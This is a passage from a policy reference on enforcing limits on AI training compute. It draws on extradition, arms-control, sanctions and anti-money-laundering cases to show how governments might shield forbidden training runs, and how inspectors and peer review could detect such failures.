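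Prosecutors can sometimes satisfy the double criminality test, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, by charging a different crime. In 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about business in Iran. Canada no longer had comparable sanctions on Iran, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the charge met the test because its essence was fraud. Prosecutors might use the same approach against a developer who lied to a bank or a cloud company about a training run, but it would not work against one who bought its own chips with cash and lied to nobody. A rich defendant can also resist extradition for years. Meng was still fighting hers in 2021, when American prosecutors reached an agreement with her and she went home.

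### Milan Dimitrov's 38 months

Milan Dimitrov, a Bulgarian, worked for a company in Bulgaria that bought radiation-hardened circuits from a supplier in Austin, Texas, and sent them on to Russia without the necessary American licence. Between 2014 and 2018, six wafers went through the scheme, worth about $497,000 in total and each able to yield about 180 chips. It was probably easier than usual to prove that the defendants knew about the restrictions because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, they had met the supplier in Austin in 2014 and heard about them in person.

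A Texas grand jury indicted Dimitrov, his father and the Russian businessman Ilias Sabirov in July 2020. Greek authorities detained Dimitrov in late 2022 (BTA, *Vazrazhdane Leader Comments of US Court Sentence on Bulgarian Detained in Greece*). He contested his extradition, but Greek courts at two levels approved it (BNR, *Bulgarian Milan Dimitrov may face 80 years in US prison*, 2024), and Greece handed him over in August 2024. Double criminality was probably easy to show because the EU also required licences to export such circuits.

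He pleaded guilty in November 2025 to conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency-powers statute that prosecutors used before ECRA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bulgarian National Sentenced in Austin* announced in February 2026 that the judge had sentenced him to the 38 months he had already spent in custody. About 20 of those months must have been in Greece. When a defendant expects a short sentence, custody during the extradition fight can therefore make up most of the punishment.

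American prosecutors got one of the three defendants, nearly eight years after the last shipment. Dimitrov's father and Sabirov remain fugitives, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. A charge of this kind would still restrict an AI researcher's travel, since she could no longer safely visit any country that might arrest her.

### The Tinners and the shredded files

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco helped the network of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear weapons technology. They supplied Libya's secret weapons programme with expertise and parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Urs supervised production at a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003, American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying parts from that factory to Libya, and the Libyan government gave up its programme two months later.

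German police arrested Urs in October 2004, and Germany extradited him to Switzerland the following year. The Swiss also arrested his brother and father, and seized a large collection of documents and computer files. Urs later said publicly that he had been passing information to the CIA. In 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors investigate possible espionage offences connected with the case, and then ordered officials to destroy the files. President Pascal Couchepin revealed this in May 2008. He said the files contained plans for nuclear weapons and centrifuges, which the government had to keep away from terrorists and hostile states.

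Members of the Swiss parliament who investigated the decision criticised the government for destroying everything when it could have destroyed only the bomb plans and kept the letters, invoices and bank records. Copies of some files later turned up in the prosecutors' archives. In 2012, almost eight years after the first arrest, the Tinners accepted convictions under a shortened procedure for breaking the law on war material. Urs received 50 months, Marco 41 months and their father a suspended sentence of two years. The brothers had already served their time in pre-trial detention, so neither went back to prison.

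A court that kept a sealed copy of an unlicensed model for trial would have a similar problem, because a leak would spread the kind of model the law was meant to prevent. The government might prefer to delete the copy early, particularly if its intelligence service had a source inside the laboratory. Before any deletion, the statute should require a judge's permission, an examination of the model by experts for both sides, and then a sworn technical report giving the number of weights, the training records and any test results. Less dangerous evidence, such as logs, bills and messages, should stay in the file. I think the Swiss case could have gone to a full trial on records like these, though the CIA's involvement might still have made the government reluctant.

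### A duty to extradite or prosecute

Several treaties oblige a country that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite them or to pass the case to its own prosecutors. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking, the 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material and the 1984 convention against torture all have this rule. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Sussex drafted a separate treaty to add the rule for chemical and biological weapons, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not do, but states have never adopted the draft.

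Governments can enforce the duty to prosecute or extradite against each other. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom survivors accused of mass torture, lived in Senegal for years without facing trial. Belgium asked for his extradition and then took Senegal to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that Senegal must prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar sentenced him to life in prison in 2016.

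In a compute treaty, a similar clause would require every member to make unlicensed training a crime, with the same FLOP limit and a maximum sentence of more than a year. Double criminality would then no longer be an obstacle to extradition between members. The treaty could also be the legal basis for extradition between countries that have no extradition treaty with each other, such as the United States and China. China does not extradite its citizens, so it would have to try a Chinese suspect at home. The American authorities would need to send their evidence, so the treaty should require members to share chip and billing records quickly.

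The clause would not bind a country that stayed out of the treaty. It requires prosecutors to consider the case in good faith, but it doesn't guarantee charges or a conviction. Prosecutors may honestly decide that the evidence is too weak, and another government would find it hard to tell whether they had done so or were protecting a national laboratory, especially if their own government had ordered the training run.

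## When the government wants the forbidden run

Domestic penalties and a duty to extradite or prosecute both depend on some prosecutor wanting a conviction. But a government that has joined a compute treaty may still want a very large model for its army, or want its leading laboratory to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Prosecutors may then bring no cases, even if the law defines the offence clearly and provides for long sentences.

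### Four kinds of non-enforcement

A government can fail to enforce a compute limit in four ways, and each looks different to foreign officials, journalists and inspectors.

| What the government does | Signs from outside | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the violation | Secret sites with large power supplies; refused inspections; defectors | Lawful military computing |
| Shields a favoured company | A case that stops after ministers intervene; rivals punished for the same conduct | Weak evidence |
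| Leaves the law unenforced | Few inspections; unfilled posts; official promises not to prosecute | Nobody has broken the law |
| Changes the rule or pardons the offender | A published decision, often soon after charges | Evidence that the old rule was wrong |

The failures can overlap, since a government that orders a forbidden run is unlikely to let its prosecutors investigate it. Government orders are usually the hardest of the four to detect.

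### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Between those years, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme. They set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made real vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons from diseases such as plague and anthrax. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it had about 30,000 employees at its peak.

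Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention required the Soviet government to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory, but it does not mention criminal law. Russia added specific biological weapons offences to its criminal code only in 1993. An earlier law would probably have made no difference, because Biopreparat's staff were carrying out secret decrees of the Soviet leadership, and prosecutors answered to the same Communist Party.

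The best physical clue came from Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from an army laboratory in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but no senior official appears to have stood trial for it.

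A government could hide a small forbidden training run more easily than a large one. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in a month takes about 1.4 megawatts, so the government could put the chips in an existing military computing centre. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 140 megawatts. Satellite images would probably reveal a site of that size, but they could not show whether the chips were training a model or doing permitted work.

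### Syria after 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later attributed four attacks between 2014 and 2017 to government forces, three with chlorine and one with sarin. By early 2023, the OPCW's own investigators had attributed five more, including one that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018. Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility.

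Syria could legally keep chlorine for purifying water, so destroying its declared weapons left it with the means to make new ones. Under a compute treaty, a government would similarly keep chips for permitted work.

Syria's 1949 penal code punished terrorist attacks that used poisonous substances. But under decrees of 1969 and 2008, intelligence and security officers could not be prosecuted for what they did on duty unless their superiors or the army command approved the prosecution. Human Rights Watch has criticised both decrees. No Syrian court appears to have tried an officer for a chemical attack while Assad was in power.

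Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government promised to cooperate with the OPCW. Syrian prosecutors may now be able to pursue people whom the old decrees protected, if the witnesses and records have survived. Prosecutors could also try people for a forbidden training run after a change of government. That is another reason to set a long limitation period and to give treaty inspectors their own copies of chip and power records, which a later government could not destroy.

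### Russia's criminal code

Russia's criminal code has the offences that Soviet law lacked. Article 355 sets five to ten years in prison for developing, producing or acquiring weapons of mass destruction that a treaty bans, and Article 356 sets ten to twenty years for using them.

In August 2020, Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. A German military laboratory found a Novichok nerve agent in his body, and OPCW laboratories confirmed it. Russian officials denied that the state had poisoned him and refused to open a criminal case. In *Navalny v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his right to life by failing to investigate effectively.

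The US State Department concluded in May 2024 that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine. OPCW laboratories have found CS, a riot-control gas that the CWC bans as a method of warfare, in samples from the front, but the organisation's experts did not identify who had used it. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

Russia's code contains the offences and sets severe sentences, but the Navalny case gives a better test than the text of the law, and outsiders could apply it to a compute law. When a credible laboratory or inspector reports a violation, outsiders can ask whether prosecutors opened a case, whom they questioned and whether they published a result.

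### When a prosecutor has to stop

An honest prosecutor can also shield a company. In 2004, Britain's Serious Fraud Office began investigating whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes in connection with Saudi contracts. Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism, and the office's director dropped the investigation in December 2006. In *Corner House* (2008), the House of Lords held that he had acted lawfully because he had judged in good faith that British lives were at risk.

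The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention forbids governments from letting national economic interests, relations with another state or the suspect's identity influence foreign bribery cases. A compute treaty could copy this clause. However, *Corner House* suggests that a court may still defer to a government that claims lives are at stake, and a government that wanted a forbidden model for defence would make that claim.

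Some American politicians suspect that officials protected Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over diverted chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter of 15 November 2026 in which Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. Commerce put Megaspeed and six linked companies on the Entity List on 23 November, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

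That same day, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Schneider's *Jensen Returns* quotes the board as citing "input from senior levels of the United States government". One of Schneider's guests, the former White House official Peter Harrell, thought it plausible that the government had promised a pardon or a lenient settlement, but this was conjecture. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) notes that nobody had accused Huang or Nvidia of illegal sales.

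Agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in June 2025, so a wish to avoid warning suspects explains little of the delay in listing the company after that. But Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and according to The Korea Times it had also held off listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. This looks more like a general pause than special protection for Megaspeed, although the pause could also have suited Nvidia. Democratic lawmakers have begun to investigate Nvidia's influence.

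### An $850 billion penalty that nobody collected

The US government has also openly declined to enforce a law. In 2024, Congress barred app stores from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and it took effect two days later. On 20 January, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days, a period he extended several times.

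The Attorney General told Apple and Google in writing that the Justice Department was giving up any claims against them, and both restored the app. Only the Attorney General could sue for the penalty. Under Becker's formula, even an $850 billion penalty has no deterrent effect if the chance of punishment is zero.

Neglect of enforcement is harder to recognise when a government does not announce it. Budgets, inspections and referrals to prosecutors are better evidence of it than the number of cases. By these measures, the United States has not abandoned its chip controls. Congress has increased BIS's budget. The Los Angeles Times reported that agents arrested the computer dealer Greg Lui in the same week that Trump signed an order rejecting calls to regulate AI.

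### The H200 reversal

The same administration undercut one of its own chip prosecutions by relaxing the rule it was based on. The Justice Department (2025) filed a complaint under seal against Benlin Yuan, a defendant in Operation Gatekeeper, on 28 November 2025, and filed one against Fanyue Gong on 2 December. At the time, exporting H200 chips to China required a licence from BIS, and its default was to refuse.

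The department announced the operation on 8 December. Hours later, Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) also dates both announcements to that day. The government would take 25 per cent of the sales, The Washington Times (2025) reported. BIS did not change the rule until 13 January 2026, when it replaced the presumption of denial with a review of each application. The conditions include independent testing of the chips in the United States and checks on the buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

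All the alleged smuggling by Gong and Yuan therefore took place under the old rule. Both men pleaded not guilty. The Wire China reported that the ring tried to smuggle about 7,000 chips, which it called a relatively small number because leading AI companies use hundreds of thousands. But an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 7,000 of them could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for stricter duties, in about six weeks.

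Lawyers for one of the men argued that the White House's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove his innocence. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt in Houston ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished presidential material about the policy. He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department both belonged to the executive branch, which prosecutes crimes. He had indicated that he would dismiss the case if prosecutors did not comply. Prosecutors asked him to reconsider and claimed the material was privileged.

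The trial was due to begin on 15 June. Late that day, the judge withdrew his demand for White House records and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The reversal had given the defence an argument and complicated the prosecution's preparation, but had not led to an acquittal or a dismissal. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need to call a licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the rule at the time.

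FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports* raised the same problem about the Florida case. The overlap is smaller than the headline suggests because only one of the alleged shipments consisted of H200s.

### Does a later rule excuse an earlier run?

American courts generally apply the rule that was in force when the defendant acted. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of beef sellers under a price regulation that officials had since revoked. It had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Chambers* (1934), after a constitutional amendment ended Prohibition and removed the basis for pending alcohol cases.

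European human rights law is more generous to defendants. In *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that if criminal laws change between the offence and the final judgment, courts must apply the version most favourable to the accused. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit is 10^25, and the government raises the limit to 10^26 before the final judgment. An American prosecutor could probably continue the case, while a European defendant would have a strong argument for acquittal. A European court might still decide that raising the compute limit did not change the offence itself.

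A compute statute should therefore state that raising the limit does not excuse earlier runs. *Scoppola* may make such a clause unenforceable in some countries, but without one a government could spare a favoured laboratory from penalties by raising the limit. The regulator should also have to publish its technical reasons for any increase. If it raises the limit a week after prosecutors charge a company, and cites no new evidence about the danger, outsiders will have reason to suspect that it is protecting the company.

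### Pakistan's pardon of A.Q. Khan

Pakistan acted more directly in 2004, when President Pervez Musharraf pardoned Khan on 5 February. The day before, Khan had confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad and said that the government had not authorised it.

Prosecutors could have considered charges under the Official Secrets Act of 1923 and existing trade rules. In September 2004, Pakistan passed a law on nuclear and biological exports with a maximum sentence of 14 years, but it came too late to cover Khan's deals. No court annulled the pardon, although its legal basis was doubtful. Article 45 of the constitution lets the president pardon a sentence passed by a court or other authority, and nobody had sentenced Khan.

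The government pardoned Khan but kept him under house arrest until a court ended most of the restrictions in 2009. It never let foreign investigators question him directly, and there was no trial at which witnesses might have explained how much the army knew. A government that had encouraged a forbidden training run could likewise use a pardon to keep the developer from revealing who had approved it.

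### Military exemptions

A government may not need to break or change a law that already exempts it. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including a private company working for a defence ministry.

According to the Act's introductory notes, its rules apply if someone later uses an excluded system for civilian purposes. This works for duties about how people use a system, because those duties can start when the use changes. A compute limit would apply too late, after the training was over. For example, a company could train a huge model under a defence contract, then ask permission to sell it to the public.

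The safest compute law would have no military exemption and would expressly bind ministers and soldiers, as section 37 of Britain's Chemical Weapons Act does. If a legislature insists on an exemption, it should let the military keep its work secret but not exceed the limit on the size of a training run. A small group of cleared inspectors could then count the chips in a military data centre without learning what the model was for.

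### Immunity, discretion and pardons

Even without an exemption, the people who gave the order may have immunity. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents have absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers, including directing prosecutors, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. A president who ordered a defence agency to exceed a compute limit would probably never face charges, even after leaving office.

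The officials and contractors who obeyed could still face federal charges, but government lawyers can protect them by advising in advance that the run is lawful. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that several brutal interrogation methods were lawful. The department later withdrew the advice, but in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that he would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on it in good faith. A secret legal opinion that some stage of a run was not "training" could protect a laboratory's staff in the same way.

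American states could not easily punish a training run that the federal government wanted. Under *In re Neagle* (1890), a state cannot prosecute a federal officer for an act that federal law authorised and the officer's duty reasonably required. A company training a model under a federal contract would probably claim similar protection, though its claim would be weaker.

Prosecutors can also decline to act without giving reasons. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. A statute can overcome that presumption against review by setting clear instructions, such as requiring the regulator to order a shutdown whenever inspectors confirm that a run has exceeded the limit. Forcing a criminal prosecution would be much harder, because courts regard the decision to prosecute as the executive's.

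A US president can pardon a federal crime as soon as someone has committed it, without waiting for charges. The power also covers companies. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, about two months after a court fined it $100 million. But a president cannot pardon offences under state law, so a state penalty for unlicensed training would still apply after a federal pardon. Congress would have to allow such penalties in the national law.

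A pardon also cannot restore a model once every copy has been destroyed. If a court still holds a sealed copy as evidence, the statute should forbid the government from returning it to a pardoned developer who has no licence.

### Independent prosecutors

An independent prosecutor needs protection from dismissal, a secure budget and access to secret files. The United States had a law for appointing independent counsels, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), but Congress let it lapse in 1999. Special counsels now normally work under Justice Department rules, which let the Attorney General dismiss them for misconduct or other good cause.

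Italian prosecutors have more freedom because they are independent of the government, and the constitution obliges them to prosecute crimes. In 2003, CIA officers kidnapped the Egyptian cleric Abu Omar in Milan with help from Italian intelligence. Prosecutors pursued the case against the government's wishes, and in 2009 a court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, nearly all of them CIA staff.

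The government then limited the convictions' effect. Italian justice ministers mostly declined to seek the Americans' extradition. Successive governments claimed that evidence about Italian intelligence chiefs was a state secret, which led to the chiefs' acquittal. Italian presidents pardoned several of the Americans. In *Nasr and Ghali v. Italy* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights criticised Italy for using secrecy to let the people responsible escape punishment.

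The Milan prosecutors established publicly what had happened, and the Americans they convicted could no longer travel safely in Europe. An independent prosecutor might achieve at least as much in a compute case, but a government like the Soviet one would never have created such a post.

### Private lawsuits

Private plaintiffs need a law that lets them sue, evidence and usually an injury of their own. Brewer (2026), in *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, describes a Texas case against chipmakers whose products Russia allegedly used in missiles that killed Ukrainian civilians. The plaintiffs could point to a terrible injury, and Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 per cent of them American (Fortune, 2026). The judge still dismissed their negligence claims on 1 July 2026, but let them try again.

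A forbidden training run may not have injured anyone yet, so American federal courts would probably dismiss a suit by a campaign group that objected only because the run was dangerous or illegal. A rival laboratory that had obeyed the limit would have a better claim, since it could show lost customers. The statute should let such rivals ask a court to stop the run, as well as sue for damages.

Some countries' courts are more open to lawsuits from campaign groups. In February 2024, a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel after three organisations sued. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the ban in October 2025 but told the government to reassess the export licence. A similar lawsuit could make a minister reconsider a training licence, but only if the government obeyed the court.

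A court can dismiss the case before then to protect state secrets. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against a Boeing subsidiary that had allegedly arranged flights for the CIA's secret prisoners. The government was not the original defendant, but the court accepted its claim that a trial would risk revealing state secrets. A laboratory with a military contract could expect the government to make the same claim on its behalf.

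### Inspectors with their own access

Inspectors can expose a violation even when a prosecutor is reluctant to act, if they have a treaty right to enter, their own instruments and the freedom to publish what they find. American and British experts visited four Soviet Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts restricted what they could see and gave evasive answers, but the experts left convinced that the Soviet biological programme was offensive. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate that could have visited earlier.

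Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise "challenge inspection" of another. No member used that power in the treaty's first 28 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or an embarrassing failure. In Syria, Assad's government refused to let the team identifying those behind chemical attacks visit the sites, so the investigators relied on samples, munition fragments, videos and witnesses.

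Training leaves no casualties or shell fragments to examine, so inspectors of AI chips would depend more on access to the sites. They should therefore visit on a schedule, without a government having to request each inspection, and keep continuously reporting meters in every declared cluster. A determined government could expel the inspectors or disconnect the meters, but other states would see that immediately, possibly weeks before the run finished. The meters would still not cover an undeclared cluster.

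### Prosecution by another state

After Pakistan pardoned Khan, courts in Germany, South Africa and Switzerland convicted members of his network. The United States penalised BAE after Britain dropped its Saudi investigation. In 2010, the company paid $400 million and pleaded guilty to offences that included making false statements about its compliance with anti-bribery rules, but it did not admit bribery.

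Chip smugglers also face prosecution in more than one country. Prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). A foreign prosecutor needs a link to the offence, such as a supplier, bank or suspect in the prosecutor's own country. Foreign prosecution works best against companies with international business, and would do little against a military laboratory that already had its chips and whose staff never travelled.

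Britain has charged three Russian intelligence officers over the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury. Russia denies involvement and does not extradite its citizens, so none has stood trial.

Foreign officials may also have immunity. In 2002, the International Court of Justice ruled that Belgium could not issue an arrest warrant for Congo's serving foreign minister, even for alleged war crimes. French judges issued a warrant for Assad in 2023 over the Ghouta attacks. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when it was issued. Judges then issued a new warrant, which they could do because he had since lost power.

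Lower officials have immunity for official acts, though many courts reject that immunity for crimes such as torture and genocide. Unlicensed training is not such a crime under international law, so a compute treaty would have to state that officials cannot claim this immunity when prosecuted in other member states. Governments would probably resist extending the waiver to serving heads of state.

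### A court for unwilling states

The International Criminal Court (ICC) can take a case when the state responsible is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to investigate or prosecute. Article 17 of its statute lists the signs of unwillingness: proceedings meant to shield the suspect, and unjustified delay or a lack of independence or impartiality that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. Article 27 removes the immunity of officials, including heads of state.

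A compute treaty could borrow these tests, though they would be easier to apply to some failures than to others. A sham trial of a laboratory's most junior engineer would fit the shielding test. A prompt pardon after an honest trial would be harder to classify. If the government actually raised the compute limit, there might be nothing left to prosecute, so judges would need the power to decide whether it had done so to protect someone.

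The present ICC could not take these cases. Its statute does not cover unlicensed training, and it can try people but not companies. It normally needs the consent of the country where the crime took place or of the suspect's country, and the United States, China and Russia have not joined. The Security Council can refer other cases, but any permanent member can veto a referral, as Russia and China did for Syria in 2014. A new compute court would face the same problem if the countries with the most chips stayed out.

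An international court would also need someone to make arrests. The ICC issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, which Russia denies was a crime. In September 2024 he visited Mongolia, an ICC member, and its government did not arrest him. In 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC's prosecutor and several judges over cases involving Americans and Israelis.

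The International Criminal Court issued its arrest warrant for Putin nearly 13 months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. In that time, 100,000 H100s could complete 13 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Judges could punish the people responsible for a forbidden run after a change of government, but to stop one in progress, other states would have to halt chip deliveries or cut off rented computing within days.

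## Judging whether a country's law would work

Before governments cut off chips or rented computing to a country that tolerates forbidden training, they need to know that its law is not working. They cannot learn that from the statute alone. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the most developed method for checking whether a country's laws work. It is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime) and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The FATF has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to most other countries.

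### Two sets of grades

Experts from several governments review another country's system by reading its laws and then visiting to question officials and businesses. For technical compliance, they compare the country's laws and institutions with the FATF's 40 Recommendations and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each Recommendation.

Assessors using the Financial Action Task Force's method judge how effective a country's system is by grading eleven outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. The outcomes cover understanding the risks, cooperating with other countries, supervising banks, supervising other businesses such as estate agents, knowing who really owns companies, using financial intelligence, punishing launderers, confiscating criminal property, punishing people who finance terrorism, cutting off terrorists' money, and cutting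 off money for weapons of mass destruction.

FATF's manual for assessors (2022) places the burden of proof on the country under review, so if a government provides no evidence that its system works, assessors must conclude that it doesn't. They may not rely on case counts alone, because a large number of investigations can still miss the most serious offenders. They must also look at each stage separately, since a country with good detectives can fail if its prosecutors never bring charges.

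Under the procedures FATF (2022) adopted for the current round of reviews, a country has three years after its review to correct the problems. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which can include a public statement of concern. Reviews now take place every six years instead of about every ten.

The FATF also publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. In the previous round, low grades on six of the eleven outcomes could start the listing process, however good the country's laws were. The FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made enough changes to leave the process (FATF, 2022). The Cayman Islands, for example, still had to show that it was prosecuting all types of laundering and that the penalties were severe enough to deter it (FATF, 2022). It left the list in 2023.

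Listing a country works partly because it makes banks and investors more cautious. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's GDP. The parties to a compute treaty could publish a similar list and require chip sellers and cloud companies to run extra checks on customers in the listed countries.

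### Good laws, few convictions

By the end of 2021, reviewers had assessed 120 jurisdictions in the previous round. The table shows how often, on average, countries earned one of the top two grades.

| Group | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries, reviewed through regional bodies | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The gap was wider for punishing launderers. Only 9 per cent of the 120 jurisdictions had a high or substantial grade for investigating and prosecuting them, and among countries outside the FATF only 1 per cent did. All 59 countries in a sample had laws that let courts confiscate criminal property, but only 19 per cent of the 120 jurisdictions earned a good grade for confiscating it. According to eucrim's *MONEYVAL Annual Report for 2022*, members of the FATF's regional body in Europe had excellent results on legislation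 but particularly weak ones on convictions and confiscation.

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the FATF updated the technical grades whenever a country improved its laws but left the effectiveness grades as they were after the original visit. Pakistan is an extreme case. In September 2022, Dawn reported that the country complied with 38 of the 40 Recommendations but had a moderate or better grade on only one of the eleven effectiveness outcomes. Those effectiveness grades came from a 2018 visit, and Pakistan had changed many laws since.

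In the current round of Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluations, which began in 2024, assessors regrade both a country's compliance with FATF's standards and the effectiveness of its system. Malaysia is now at least largely compliant with all 40 Recommendations, according to RegTech Analyst's *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, but APG, the regional body for Asia and the Pacific, found that Malaysia had difficulty turning laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) rates Belgium's laundering offence as largely compliant, but ACAMS (2025) reported that the country got only a moderate grade on nine of the eleven effectiveness outcomes.

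Other countries have done better. Singapore earned a substantial grade on seven outcomes and a moderate one on four, according to Mothership (2026). Latvia earned the highest grade on three of the first six outcomes, according to ratings FATF (2026) published in May. Because the assessors do give some countries good grades, a poor grade is more informative.

### How countries prepare for the examiners

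The FATF complains that many governments take a "tick box" approach, passing laws without paying attention to results. Nearly two-thirds of the 59 sampled countries finished a required study of their money-laundering risks in the year before the assessors arrived, which left many of them no time to act on what they found. Malaysia introduced several reforms shortly before the assessors visited, too late for anyone to judge their effect.

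A government can also improve its statistics by prosecuting easy cases. The most common laundering investigations concern criminals who handle their own money, often in small sums, while professionals who launder for organised gangs rarely face charges. FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* (2022) therefore focuses the new round on the areas of highest risk, not just those where convictions are easy to get.

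Outside critics go further. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in 2018 that the FATF's "outcomes" mostly describe official activity and do not measure whether crime has fallen. That year, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday criticised the reviews for making little use of data, and argued that nobody had properly evaluated whether the whole system achieves its aims.

Pol's objection would be easier to answer for a compute limit. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, but an assessor can compare the number of chips a country imports with the number in its declared clusters. If 30,000 chips are missing from the declarations, the law is failing, even if the regulator has conducted many inspections.

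Peer review would also be more difficult because few governments employ people who can read a training log, and those that do may be protecting their own laboratories. If American and Chinese experts reviewed each other's countries, each side could write a harsh report to harm the other or a lenient one in exchange for leniency. Review teams that also included experts from countries without frontier laboratories would reduce both risks.

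### What the OPCW counts

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compiles annual totals from governments' own reports, mainly counting the measures those governments have adopted. By July 2025, 150 of its 193 members had reported full criminal penalties for breaking the main prohibitions of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But none of the seven "initial measures" that OPCW staff check concerns investigations, charges or convictions. The OPCW therefore lists Russia among the states with complete legislation, even though Russian prosecutors refused to open a case over the poisoning of Alexei Navalny.

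Self-reports can be wrong even when governments are honest. In 2025 some OPCW member states reported less complete laws than they had in earlier years, partly because officials had lost track of their own legislation. OPCW staff asked them to check, and some then corrected their answers.

The reports do show that countries update their laws slowly. In 2019 the OPCW's members agreed to add Novichok nerve agents to the treaty's list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, 82 members had applied it in national law, 12 were still amending their rules, and 99 had either not amended them or not told the OPCW that they had. If a compute treaty lowered its FLOP limit and countries responded this slowly, a training run banned in some member states could remain legal in others for years.

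Self-reporting is faster than outside review. The OPCW publishes a status for every member each year, whereas the FATF and its regional bodies took more than eight years to review 120 jurisdictions. A compute treaty could accept written reports from countries with no large clusters and send reviewers every year to the much smaller number that have them.

### Ten things to check

The checklist and scores below are this reference's own construction. No treaty body uses them, and nobody has tested them on a real country.

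| Item | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a sham |
|---|---|---|
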